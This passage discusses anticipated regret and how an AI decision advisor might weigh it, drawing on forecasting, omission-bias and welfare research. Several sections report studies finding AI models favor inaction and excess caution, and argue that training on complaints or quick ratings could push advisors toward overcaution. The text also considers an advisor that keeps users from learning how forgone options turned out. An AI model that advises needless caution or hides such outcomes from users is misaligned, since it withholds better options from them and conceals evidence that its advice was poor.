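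The order of the questions also affects people's predictions. Ebert, Gilbert and Wilson (2009), in *Forecasting and Backcasting*, asked 99 students to predict how happy they would be one or two weeks after winning $1,000 to spend on their car. Some first imagined the moment they heard the news. Others first predicted how they would feel at the later date without the win, a method the researchers call backcasting. The first group predicted an average happiness of 6.85 out of 9, and the backcasters predicted 7.73. The backcasters also thought more about the prize alone. Across four studies, which included unpleasant events, backcasters expected events to affect their feelings more.

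An advisor could therefore get two different forecasts from the same user by changing the order of its questions. It might ask her to imagine the day the company closes and then the following year, or it might ask her to imagine an ordinary day next year and then add the failure, which would probably make the failure seem worse. Neither order is neutral, so a developer who wants to use these answers should test how much they change with the order.

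### Keeping the option to change one's mind

A user who fears regret may prefer a choice she can reverse. Gilbert and Ebert studied this preference by teaching students to develop photographs. Each student made two prints and gave one away. Half could swap their prints during the next few days, and half had to make a final choice immediately. The researchers analyzed data from 55 of the 64 students.

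Students predicting their feelings expected the chance to swap to make no difference. But among those who reported their actual feelings, liking for the print they had kept increased more when the choice was final. Only one student asked to swap. The others who could have swapped were as content with the arrangement as those who couldn't, so they apparently didn't notice its effect on them. The difference in liking remained about a week after the deadline, although by then it was only marginally significant.

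Students who knew their choice was final might have chosen more carefully. In a second experiment, Gilbert and Ebert therefore had 60 students choose between two art posters before telling them whether they could exchange their choice. Only the students who couldn't exchange their poster came to like it more. The researchers then described this experiment to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather join. About 66% chose the version that allowed exchanges, in which people had ended up less satisfied.

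Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people start to make the best of a choice once they can't change it. A buyer who can still return a small sports car keeps asking whether it is too cramped, while a buyer who can't return it learns to enjoy the size. But they also note that being able to reverse a choice is valuable when people know little about an option and could make a terrible mistake, as with jobs and marriage.

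The job example shows how valuable keeping an option open can be. Suppose the user's employer will hold her job open for six months, and she will know by then whether there is demand for the product. If she can return without any loss, leaving is worth an average of 71 units instead of 56, the same as if she knew the demand in advance. The dissatisfaction caused by keeping the option open would have to average 15 units to cancel this advantage. A lingering doubt about a poster is hardly evidence of dissatisfaction that large. An advisor should usually recommend taking the employer's offer, and perhaps suggest a firm date for the final decision. For a choice between two similar apartments, it could more reasonably suggest choosing one and ending the search.

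### Why people do not learn from their errors

Adults have had many chances to learn that disappointments pass. Meyvis and colleagues propose that they fail to learn this partly because they misremember their forecasts. Three days before the 2005 Super Bowl, they asked students to predict their general happiness five days after the game if their team lost. The 19 fans of the losing team who cared about the result predicted an average of 3.95 on a seven-point scale. Five days after the game, their happiness averaged 4.89, but they remembered predicting 4.47, which made their error seem less than half its actual size.

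The McCain supporters also remembered their forecasts as closer to their current feelings than they had been. They had predicted 1.89, felt 2.73, and remembered predicting 2.44. Some recalled their forecast before rating their current feelings, so a wish to sound consistent with an earlier answer is unlikely to explain the error. Meyvis and colleagues think people start from how they feel now when they try to recall what they predicted.

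People can also fail to learn from the error because they misremember the experience or don't apply what they learned to other situations. Meyvis and colleagues cite cyclists who overestimated how much they would enjoy a trip but later remembered enjoying it as much as they had expected. They also describe an experiment in which people learned that the flavor of one jellybean didn't affect their enjoyment of the next, and remembered this correctly, but still expected such contrasts to affect their enjoyment of ice cream and songs.

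Reminding people of their forecasts is a fairly simple remedy for misremembering them. In two further studies, on an important purchase and on eating candies, such reminders helped people learn, and those who remembered their forecasts more accurately adjusted their next ones more. An AI advisor that keeps a record of earlier conversations could provide these reminders. If the user predicted two years ago that she would never get over losing a promotion, the advisor could show her that prediction and ask how long the disappointment lasted. She would have to consent to the advisor storing the record, and one past disappointment is limited evidence about how she would react to a failed company. But the reminder lets her correct her own forecast instead of having to trust the advisor's correction.

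### What an advisor should do with the forecast

An advisor could use the user's forecast as given, correct it for a known bias, or replace it with reports from people who made the same choice. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, used speed dates to test the third option. Students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date more accurately from another student's report alone of how much they had enjoyed meeting the same person than from information about that person, though they expected the information to be the better guide. Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting what we will like*, add that asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend. This is encouraging for AI advisors, which will mostly have reports from strangers.

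Enjoying a date is very different from regretting a career decision, so it is worth asking when replacement should work. Suppose forecasts are too high or too low by *b* on average. Let *s*F be the standard deviation of the forecasts, *s*E the standard deviation of the feelings people later report, and *r* the correlation between the two. The average squared error is then

- *b*² + *s*F² + *s*E² − 2*r* × *s*F × *s*E for the forecast as given
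- *s*F² + *s*E² − 2*r* × *s*F × *s*E for the forecast corrected by *b*
- *s*E² for the average report from other people

Correction removes an error that everyone shares. Replacement also removes the noise in individual forecasts, but it ignores everything the user knows about herself. The narrow losses in Fernandez-Duque and Landers' experiment give *b* = 41, *s*F = 48 and *s*E = 52. They don't give *r*, because one group of students predicted the loss and another experienced it. The table therefore shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for three possible values of *r*.

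| Estimate of the user's regret | Typical error if *r* = 0.3 | Typical error if *r* = 0.6 | Typical error if *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her forecast as given | 72 | 61 | 47 |
| Her forecast corrected for the average bias | 60 | 45 | 23 |
| The average report from other people | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| The average report, adjusted using her forecast | 50 | 42 | 23 |

On these figures, the user's own forecast beats the average report only if *r* is above about 0.80. A corrected forecast beats the average report if *r* is above about 0.46. The method in the last row starts from the average report and adjusts it toward the user's forecast by an amount that depends on how well such forecasts have tracked people's later feelings. This method does at least as well as the others only if the developer has a good estimate of *r*. Getting that estimate requires following the same people from forecast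 to outcome.

To correct a user's prediction, an advisor also needs to know the direction of the bias. The research doesn't support a standard discount on regret, because students in one version of a pricing game exaggerated the effect of a near miss and students in another underestimated it. In the job example, a user who predicts 15 units of regret after failure should leave. But if she underestimates her regret in the same proportion as the students in the second version, she would feel about 21 units and should stay.

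Other people's reports may not predict this user's regret well. Founders who write about their failed companies online may be unusually bitter or unusually proud of what they learned. People who left a secure job may also have minded the risk less than this user does. The best reports would come from people with similar savings, family responsibilities and attitudes to risk, asked at a set time after their company failed. Some will have rationalized the outcome, but their reports of regret can still be accurate, because a person who has persuaded herself that the failure was for the best does feel less regret, whether or not she chose well.

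An AI system could also make its own forecast from what the user has told it. The system may have learned about regret largely from novels, advice columns and people's worries about the future, so its forecasts could repeat the errors people make when they imagine regret. A developer should therefore test the forecasts against what users report months later, not just against what other people think those users would feel. The developer should also compare them with the users' own forecasts and the average report.

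Until such tests exist for a given kind of decision, the user's forecast is most useful as information about her. If she expects to regret a failed venture for a long time, the advisor can ask why. She may remember a business failure that took her father ten years to get over, which is a reason to expect more regret than other founders report. Or she may only be picturing the day she has to tell her friends, in which case the advisor has reason to look more closely at what those founders felt a year later.

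## When avoiding regret makes advice more cautious

A user's regret also depends on what she will find out. If she leaves her job to start a company with a colleague and it fails, she will know what she gave up. If she stays and the colleague drops the plan for lack of a partner, she will never learn whether the company would have succeeded.

Suppose each unit of shortfall she knows about causes her one unit of regret. Staying has an expected shortfall of 21 units, but she won't know about it, so her expected regret is 0. Leaving brings an expected regret of 0.3 × 50 = 15. An advisor that minimizes felt regret therefore tells her to stay, although leaving is worth 6 units more on average.

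Psychologists call the missing information "feedback on the rejected option." Let *q* be the probability that she will hear how the venture did if she stays. Her expected regret from staying is 21*q*, so an advisor that minimizes only felt regret recommends the venture once *q* exceeds 15/21, or about 0.71. An advisor that subtracts felt regret from welfare compares 50 − 21*q* for staying with 56 − 15 for the venture, and recommends the venture once *q* exceeds about 0.43.

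If *q* is zero, even this second advisor recommends staying to anyone who feels more than 0.4 units of regret for each unit of shortfall. That advice may be reasonable. Zeelenberg (1999) argues in *The use of crying over spilled milk* that acting on anticipated regret can be rational if the person predicts the regret accurately, because avoiding a bad feeling also satisfies a need. But the assumption that *q* is zero is doubtful, because a user who never hears about the company may still wonder about it.

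An advisor that minimizes felt regret could also reduce *q*, for example by suggesting that she stop following her colleague's news. This might make her feel better, but it would hide from her any evidence that the advice was poor.

As with her job, people who turn down a safe option usually know what they would have received. The results of many risky options stay unknown unless somebody tries them, so avoiding regret often looks like caution. But some risky options have public results. For example, a user who decides against buying shares in a listed company can look up the price every day.

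### What people choose when they expect to find out

Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues tested the effect of feedback in three experiments, published in *Consequences of regret aversion* (1996). Participants chose between two equally attractive gambles, one safer and one riskier, and always learned the result of the one they chose. Some knew they would also learn the safer gamble's result whatever they chose, and most of them picked the safer one. Others knew this about the riskier gamble, and they picked the riskier one more often. By choosing the gamble whose result they would see anyway, both groups could avoid finding out whether the other would have been better. In one experiment, participants also explained their choices, and those who expected the additional feedback mentioned regret more often than a control group that did not expect it.

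Because the gambles were equally attractive to begin with, a slight influence was enough to change a choice. The experiments therefore show the direction of the effect, but not how much welfare people would give up to avoid regret.

The same pattern appears in shopping. Inman and Zeelenberg found that buyers were more likely to choose a risky product when they expected feedback on it, and less likely when they expected feedback on the less risky one. The effect was larger when switching products was costly. If this carries over to careers, where switching is very costly, feedback could matter more to the user than to these shoppers.

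Feedback can also make people bolder in bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal, so a low offer is risky. Zeelenberg and Beattie, in *Consequences of Regret Aversion-2* (1997), found that people who expected to learn what their rejected options would have brought could take more risks in investment decisions and in this game. In a further experiment, they told proposers how much less they could have offered without being rejected. Proposers who had offered 10 guilders too much felt more regret than those who had offered 2 too much, and made lower offers in the next round.

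Regret may not explain every effect of feedback. World Wide's *Regret Avoidance* page summarizes seven experiments with 538 participants in which feedback consistently increased risk-taking. If people were only avoiding unwelcome comparisons, feedback on a safe option should have reduced risk-taking.

Asking people about regret can change what they choose. Zeelenberg describes a study by Simonson in which consumers who had thought about how much they would regret a wrong decision were more likely to buy a well-known, expensive brand than a cheaper, lesser-known one that might have been better. An advisor that asks "Which would you regret more?" may push the user toward staying with the familiar option before it has recommended anything. This influence can also be useful. In research by Richard and colleagues, drawing people's attention to the regret they might feel after unsafe sex led to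 less risky behavior over the next five months.

### Regret as a reason to gamble

Regret aversion can also favor a risky option. Suppose the venture has a 0.1 chance of being worth 400 units and a 0.9 chance of being worth 0. Its expected welfare is 40 units, compared with 50 for the job. But the user would miss out on 350 units if she stayed and the company succeeded, and would lose only 50 if she left and it failed, so minimax regret favors leaving. The average squared shortfall is also lower for leaving (0.9 × 50² = 2,250) than for staying (0.1 × 350² = 12,250).

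If ten users follow this advice, about nine will lose 50 units each and one will gain 350. Together they will be 100 units worse off than if they had all kept their jobs.

Even a very small weight on regret produces this result. If the advisor subtracts *k* times the squared shortfall from welfare, staying is worth 50 − 12,250*k* and leaving is worth 40 − 2,250*k*, so leaving is better once *k* exceeds 0.001. In the original example, regret changed the advice from leaving to staying once *k* exceeded 0.05. However, even at a *k* of 0.001, missing the big success would cause 122.5 units of regret, more than twice what the job is worth to her. A developer who squares shortfalls should check whether users feel that strongly about a missed windfall.

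Felt regret favors the long shot only if the user also finds out what she missed. The Dutch Postcode Lottery draws postcodes instead of ticket numbers, so someone who didn't buy a ticket can still learn that one for her address would have won. She may also learn that her neighbors bought one.

Zeelenberg and Pieters, in *Consequences of regret aversion in real life*, compared this lottery with the Dutch State Lottery, which is also national, televises its draws and offers prizes in the millions of euros. Their four studies included a survey of 100 people in two Dutch cities and another of 400 members of a national panel, half of whom played each lottery. They concluded that anticipated regret influences decisions to play, and that the effect depends on the feedback a lottery gives. The evidence is limited because people who choose one lottery may differ from those who choose the other, and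 some players may also want to support the charities that the Postcode Lottery funds. Still, some people seem to buy a gamble that loses money on average in order to avoid regret.

Regret avoidance can therefore lead an advisor to recommend too much risk or too little. A developer who worries that it will make an advisor too timid could first ask what users will learn about the outcomes, and how far the recommended option could fall short of the alternatives.

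### Acting and doing nothing

Another reason regret can favor staying is that people often expect to regret harm from something they did more than equal harm from doing nothing. In *The Psychology of Preferences* (1982), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors. Paul considers switching his shares to another company, decides against it, and finds that switching would have made him $1,200 better off. George already owns shares in that other company, switches out of them, and misses the same $1,200. Of the people asked, 92% thought George would feel more regret.

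Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm from inaction to equal or smaller harm from action. Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer things as they are. Both favor the user staying in her current job, but they would conflict if she had to reapply to keep it. Omission bias would then favor letting the job go, while status quo bias would favor reapplying.

In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) studied a case of harmful inaction. They asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Participants stated the highest vaccine death rate they would accept for their own child. Anyone who wanted to minimize the child's risk of death would accept any rate below 10 per 10,000. Many participants demanded a much lower rate, averaging about 5. Some explained that they would be more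 responsible for a death caused by the vaccine than for one caused by the flu.

If a parent refuses a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000 children, their child's risk of death rises by 4 in 10,000. An advisor that supports the refusal to spare the parent possible regret over vaccinating would help increase that risk.

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions*, disputed that such studies show a general reluctance to vaccinate, and did not find a disproportionate number of non-vaccinators in their own research. Their objection matters for advice because people who expect to regret *not* vaccinating have a reason to vaccinate. The effect of inaction on regret also depends on earlier outcomes. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (2002), Zeelenberg and colleagues found that, after a soccer team lost a match, people expected a coach who kept the same team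 and lost again to feel more regret than one who changed the team and lost again. By the same logic, a user whose job has been going badly for two years may have more to regret if she stays.

The economist Steven Levitt studied real decisions in *Heads or Tails* (2021). He set up a website where undecided people could toss a virtual coin. Heads meant making a change, and tails meant keeping things as they were. Visitors tossed more than 20,000 coins, on questions such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. Levitt surveyed them two months and six months later. Those who got heads were about 25% more likely to have made the change. For important decisions, they were also happier after six months and more satisfied with their decision than those who got tails.

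Since the coin toss was random, the two groups should have been alike beforehand. If undecided people judged their options accurately, the result of the toss should have made little difference to their average happiness. Levitt's results suggest that they required too strong a case before making a change.

The study has important limits because its participants were willing to let a website influence a major decision, and many didn't answer the later surveys. The result applies only to those who followed the coin toss. Six months is also too short to judge a new company, since a founder may still be enjoying the freedom and living off savings. The study therefore supports a slight lean toward change when a user is truly undecided, but it gives an advisor no reason to unsettle someone who is content with her job.

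### Regret in old age

Gilovich and Medvec's research on short-run and long-run regrets gives a user another reason to take risks. In *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (1994), they asked people to compare their most regretted action with their most regretted failure to act. Looking back on the past week, 53% regretted the action more, but looking back on their whole lives, 84% regretted the failure to act more.

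Gilovich and Medvec suggest several reasons for the change. People often try to repair a bad action or find something good in it. The fears that once justified doing nothing become harder to understand years later, and people can keep imagining new benefits of the path they didn't take.

Later work broadly supports the finding about long-run regrets. Gilovich, Wang and colleagues (2003), in *Regrets of Action and Inaction Across Cultures*, found that people in China, Japan and Russia also had more regrets about inaction than action. But Feldman, Miyamoto and Loftus (1999), in *Are Actions Regretted More Than Inactions?*, found that although people reported more regrets about inaction, they did not feel those regrets more intensely. A list of life's regrets may therefore show which kind is more common but not which is more painful.

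Time can reverse the result of the calculation at the start of this section. Next spring, the user who stayed may feel no regret because she has heard nothing about the company. At seventy, still not knowing what happened, she may assume that it would have succeeded and compare her 50 units with an imagined 80. If so, staying leads to 30 units of regret, while leaving still has an expected regret of 15.

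Jeff Bezos used anticipated regret as a reason to start Amazon. In a 2001 interview, he described deciding in 1994 whether to leave a well-paid job at the investment firm D. E. Shaw to sell books online. He imagined himself at 80, wanting as few regrets as possible when he looked back. He was confident that he would not regret trying and failing, but thought that never having tried would haunt him. He called this a "regret minimization framework".

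The framework helps by keeping the prospect of a few bad months from deciding a question about a whole career. But Bezos is one very successful founder, and we rarely hear from people who reasoned the same way and lost their savings. The framework also leaves out the odds. A user who imagines herself at 80 could find the long shot just as appealing as the original venture, even though the long shot is worse than her job on average and the venture is better. An advisor can reasonably ask how she would look back on each choice, as long as it also gives her the probabilities and asks how she expects to feel in the years before she turns 80.

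### Is current AI advice too cautious?

Several studies have found excess caution in AI advice, though most tested older models. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against the greater good, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did. Most models were also biased toward answering "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. The biases reappeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Comparisons between models with and without fine-tuning suggested that the biases came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

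*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared relationship advice from four models (Ministral 8B, DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) with the most popular replies to 11,565 posts on a Reddit forum. On an index of how much the wording favored leaving a partner over staying, the Reddit replies scored 0.58 and the models scored between 0.20 and 0.40. The gap was wider on 153 posts, many involving abuse or infidelity, where at least 70% of the human comments favored leaving. There, the popular replies scored 0.87 and the models averaged 0.46.

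The models used terms such as "red flags" about as often as people did, so they did not simply miss the problem. On 891 posts that all four models classified as involving harm, they still scored only 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the Reddit replies. But Reddit is a poor standard for good advice because its voting system rewards blunt answers and its users hear only one side of the story. Van Nuenen uses the forum as a comparison and does not claim that its advice is better. The models were also small and inexpensive.

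Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that chatbots giving health advice can be "over-aligned", meaning so cautious that they harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. A needless suggestion to watch for symptoms may lead such a person to check constantly or seek unnecessary medical tests. The argument is plausible, but the supporting study is small. It put 21 questions to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model, and one of the researchers who wrote the questions also labeled the answers. The study looked only for too much caution, so it cannot show whether the same chatbots are sometimes not cautious enough.

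Evidence of risk-seeking comes mostly from small models. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) asked Llama3-8B and OLMo-2-7B to choose between gambles and sure payments while role-playing as 400 different people. Llama3-8B was risk-seeking, and its choices weighted losses only about half as much as gains. OLMo-2-7B was close to risk-neutral. Role-playing differs from giving advice, and neither model is representative of the systems people use now.

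Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) report the newest and broadest measurements in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*. They tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and kept the 29 that were competent and consistent enough for meaningful scores. They compared these models with 547 people, using surveys, gambles and personal dilemmas. In one dilemma, a person was considering a completely new career that might waste their family's time and money.

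The models were slightly more cautious than people overall, and differed less from one another than people did. On a seven-point survey of willingness to take risks, the models averaged 2.67 and people averaged 3.03. But the models were less cautious about small gambles. On average, they valued a chance of winning $10 at 18 cents less than its average payout, while people valued it at about 41 cents less. Many models treated these questions as arithmetic problems.

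Individual models could be bold on one measure and cautious on another. For the five models in the table, the advice score shows how risky their advice on people's dilemmas was compared with the average model's. Zero is average, and higher scores mean riskier advice. The last column shows how far below their average payout each model valued large gambles.

| Model | Survey score | Riskiness of advice | Discount on large gambles |
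|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.34 | 0.53 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.08 | 0.25 | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.57 | −0.74 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.46 | 0.65 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.27 | 0.04 | 42% |

Across the 29 models, the survey predicted how risky a model's advice was, but the gambles did not. Five newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, roughly fit this pattern. A developer who wants to know whether an advisor is too cautious about careers should therefore test it on career questions rather than bets.

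Some models gave regret as a reason for caution. One question offered a choice between $30,000 for certain and a 1% chance of $10 million. Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble because its average payout is higher. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the certain payment, and both pointed out that the gamble has a 99% chance of ending in regret.

This argument is based on how often regret would occur, regardless of its size. An advisor using minimax regret would recommend the gamble, because taking the certain payment could mean missing $9.97 million, while gambling could cost at most $30,000. In the original job example, minimizing the chance of regret would favor leaving if the user will hear about the company either way, since she would regret staying with probability 0.7 and leaving with probability 0.3. The certain payment may still be the best advice for most people on welfare grounds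 alone, because the first $30,000 usually improves someone's life more than the last $30,000 of $10 million.

In the 2026 results, current models were slightly more cautious than people. We don't know whether they are too cautious, because nobody followed users to see how their decisions turned out. Levitt's study gives some reason for concern, because if undecided people are already too slow to make major changes, an advisor more cautious than they are could make that worse. Fish and colleagues also found no detectable link between how risky a model's advice was and the risk attitude of the person asking, which matters for the later question of whose attitude should guide the advice.

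### Who gets the blame

An advisor's developer may have its own reasons to prefer caution. If 100 users in the original example follow advice to leave, about 30 will see their companies fail and may blame the advisor. If 100 follow advice to stay, about 70 would have done better by leaving, but many will never know. Training an advisor to reduce complaints will therefore teach it to recommend staying, for the same reason that the user feels no regret if she stays. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that health chatbots' caution serves partly to protect companies from liability.

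Ratings given immediately after the advice may have a similar effect. Fish and colleagues asked 254 people to compare replies to their own dilemmas from Grok 4.20 and from GPT-5.6 Terra, which tends to be more cautious. On a scale from −2 to 2, where negative numbers favor GPT-5.6 Terra, people's ratings averaged −0.45, while the 29 models' ratings averaged −1.35. If a developer used such models to judge an advisor's replies during training, the advisor could become more cautious than its users want.

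In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska of Kozminski University studied how people react when a decision goes badly. They asked 212 people to imagine buying airline tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in the stock market. In each scenario, an AI algorithm or a human expert gave advice, and the decision-maker either followed advice that proved wrong or rejected advice that proved right.

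Regret was about the same whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, and whether the character had followed or rejected it. But participants' willingness to use the advisor again averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale after the character followed wrong advice and 3.75 after the character rejected right advice. Participants were also somewhat more willing to return to the expert (3.00) than to the algorithm (2.71), but they did not punish the algorithm significantly more than the expert for wrong advice that the character had followed.

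The study can't separate the effect of following advice from the effect of the advice being wrong, because the two always went together. Answers to the questions measuring regret also weren't very consistent with one another, and participants only imagined their losses. The gap in willingness to return is still large enough to take seriously. Participants always learned that the other choice would have been better, so they could hold the advisor responsible for wrong advice of any kind. A user who follows cautious advice in real life often never learns this, so she may return to an advisor that steered her away from the better career.

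A developer could correct for this by finding out what happened to options that users turned down. If the colleague started the company without the user, its progress would be evidence of whether the advice to stay was good. The developer need not send her this information, since it could cause her regret. But if she asks whether the advice was right, the advisor should tell her what the developer knows.

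## What welfare is, and whether later regret reveals it

If a user follows an advisor's recommendation and later regrets it, the recommendation was not necessarily bad for her. Her regret could be a loss of welfare in itself, a sign of some other loss, or neither. Which of these it is depends partly on what welfare is.

### Regret under three accounts of welfare

Hedonists measure welfare by how a life feels. Regret is painful, so it lowers welfare, and stronger or longer-lasting regret lowers it more. But regret is a poor guide to the rest of a person's experience. A founder whose company failed may regret leaving her old job because she remembers the salary and has forgotten the boredom, even though she enjoyed running the company more than she would have enjoyed staying.

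A well-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give a person any experiences she wanted. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had done them.

Desire theories avoid this objection because they define welfare by whether the world is the way the person wants it to be. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* points out that a desire can be satisfied even if the person feels no satisfaction and never finds out. On these theories, regret can be evidence that a desire went unmet, such as the desire for a secure income. Regret may also be an unmet desire itself, because someone who regrets leaving her job wishes she had never left, and that wish can no longer come true. It is unclear whether desires about the past affect welfare. If they do, years of regret make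 her life go worse beyond the pain they cause. Some desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she were fully informed, which would exclude regret that depends on a false belief about how the other option would have turned out.

On objective list theories, goods such as friendship, achievement and knowledge benefit a person whether or not she wants them. Regret is then mainly evidence about her welfare, and it can mislead. She may regret missing a promotion that would have added little to her life, and never regret losing touch with her friends. If the list includes freedom from pain, regret also lowers her welfare directly because it is painful, but this is only one loss among many. The usual objection is that these theories can count something as good for a person even if she doesn't care about it.

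These theories disagree about whether some choices that nobody regrets were bad. Suppose the user joins the venture because she wants to build a device that helps stroke patients walk. Her colleague fakes the trial results. She retires believing that she has helped thousands of people, and dies without learning that the device never worked. A hedonist would say the deception did not make her life worse. A desire theory implies that her life went badly in the respect she cared about most. An objective list theory implies that her life was worse because she did not achieve what she set out to do and was wrong about her life's work.

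An advisor that relied on users' reports of regret would count her as a success. A developer could instead ask whether she would regret the choice if she knew the truth. This would detect what she has lost according to desire and objective list theories, but a hedonist could reply that she loses nothing until somebody tells her.

People also regret good choices. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2025) describes the philosopher McQueen's view that regret is painful self-reproach that includes the thought "I have made a mistake". If McQueen is right, regret can be wrong, as a belief can. In the original job example, a user whose venture fails made no mistake in leaving, given what she knew, so on this view her regret would be wrong.

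Her regret is therefore good evidence of a bad outcome but weak evidence of a bad decision. Suppose an advisor tells 100 users to leave their jobs to start a venture. For 90 of them, the venture has a 0.7 chance of success. The other 10, whom it advised to leave by mistake, have only a 0.3 chance. If users regret leaving exactly when the venture fails, about 27 will regret following good advice and 7 will regret following bad advice. Learning that a user regrets her choice therefore raises the probability that she received bad advice from 10% to only about 21%.

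### Arguing from later gladness

People often recommend a choice by saying "you'll be glad you did it". Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when this is a good argument. Being glad here means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, whatever the person's mood. With its hidden premise included, the argument is:

1. If you choose this, you will later prefer to have chosen it. Your preference will be reasonable and won't depend on misleading evidence.
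2. If you can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be no worse placed to judge, you should have that preference now.
3. So you should now prefer to choose this.
4. So you should choose it.

The argument from regret is its mirror image:

1. If you choose this, you will later prefer not to have chosen it. Your preference will be reasonable and won't depend on misleading evidence.
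2. If you can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be no worse placed to judge, you should have that preference now.
3. So you should now prefer not to choose this.
4. So you should not choose it.

Harman calls the shared premise Reflection for Desires. The conditions in the opening premise rule out some easy counterexamples, such as a drug that makes someone delighted with terrible decisions.

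A case from Derek Parfit, quoted in *The Unthinkable Conclusion*, is harder to dismiss. A 14-year-old girl chooses to have a child and, because she is so young, gives him a bad start in life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Parfit used the case to ask whether a choice can be wrong if the child it seems to harm would otherwise not exist.

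Harman uses a similar case to examine the girl's own reasoning. The girl can foresee that she will love her child and be glad she had him. Her preference for having had him will be reasonable even if she also comes to believe that her life would have gone much better if she had waited. She should still wait, so Reflection for Desires is false.

An obvious reply is that she will also be glad if she waits, because she will love the child she has later. The argument would then support both choices, so something is wrong with it. Harman thinks this doesn't fully explain the error, because people often conclude in such cases that either choice is reasonable, and the girl's choices are not equally reasonable.

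Comparing how glad a person would be after each choice doesn't help either, because it can favor the worse one. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she had the child, she would love it and find it unbearable to think of the child not existing, but if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad that she had been prudent.

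Harman explains that love changes what it is reasonable to prefer. The girl has no child to love yet, so she doesn't have the reason that will later justify her gladness. Expected gladness is good evidence that a choice is better when the person will be glad *because* it made things better, as when Harman expects to be glad she spent an evening writing a paper instead of going to a movie. It is poor evidence when the gladness would come from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

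The same problem can affect ordinary career advice. If the venture fails but the user meets her husband there, she may be very glad she left her job. Her gladness doesn't show that the venture was a good risk. An advisor that learned from such reports would overrate both ventures and secure jobs, because people meet their spouses in both.

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace makes a stronger claim in *The View from Here* (2013). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that affirming one's present life commits a person to affirming everything in the past that was necessary for it. Wallace calls this the affirmation dynamic. On his view, a mother may still believe that her decision was unjustified when she made it, but she cannot regret it. *Can We Intend the Past?* says that, on this view, love involves something like a willingness to bring about the conditions that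 produced what we love, even when they include wrongs that nobody should be willing to bring about.

This is hard to accept in full. A man whose parents met in a refugee camp would have to affirm the war that drove them there. Surely he can love his family and still wish the war had never happened, even knowing that he wouldn't have his family without it. But Harman and Wallace agree that a person can reasonably have no regret about a choice she should not have made, and that is the point that matters most for judging an advisor.

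The argument from regret is harder to refute with these cases. Harman considers the combined principle that if a person will reasonably be glad she did something, and would reasonably regret not doing it, she should do it. This principle does not apply to the 14-year-old, who will be glad either way. It would fail if people could have reasonable aversions that work like love in reverse, making them regret a choice that was best in every way they should care about. Harman tries to construct such a case using torture, finds it unconvincing, and leaves the question open.

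For most decisions, the opening premise is the weak point, because a user rarely knows that she will regret a choice, only that she might. Suppose the effort of applying for a grant lowers her welfare by 2 units, and the application has a 10% chance of raising it by 50. Applying then raises her welfare by 3 units on average. If she regrets every rejected application, she has a 90% chance of regretting this one, but she should still apply.

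### Matching present desires to future ones

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius has proposed a more precise principle, called Desire Reflection. If *D* is how desirable a person finds something, then

*D*(*X*) now = the average value she now expects *D*(*X*) to have later.

The principle allows her tastes to change. She can enjoy bananas today and know she will enjoy oranges tomorrow. But if she now wants a banana *for tomorrow's lunch*, she should not expect that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that lunch. One argument for the principle is a money pump like the one used against regret theory. Someone who violates it might pay 10 cents today to change a future breakfast order from orange juice to coffee, and 10 cents tomorrow to change it back.

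Desire Reflection handles gambles well. In the original job example, suppose that whatever the user decides, she will find out whether there is demand. She will then prefer leaving by 30 units if there is and staying by 50 units if there isn't. Her expected later preference for leaving is 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 6 units, which equals the venture's advantage today. She can therefore expect to regret leaving in some cases without having any reason to stay, because Desire Reflection concerns the average of her later preferences over everything she might learn.

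Another case from Parfit, which Harman discusses, is a counterexample to Desire Reflection. A patient can have a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday, she sensibly prefers the Sunday operation. Suppose she will wake on Sunday with no memory of the day before, unsure whether she has already had the worse operation or is about to have the milder one. She will hope that she had the worse one, because then it would be over. She can foresee this on Thursday, so according to Desire Reflection she should already prefer the more painful operation. A defender could answer that it is irrational to care more about future pain than past pain. Harman thinks it can be reasonable, and that in any case the later preference gives the patient no reason on Thursday to choose more pain.

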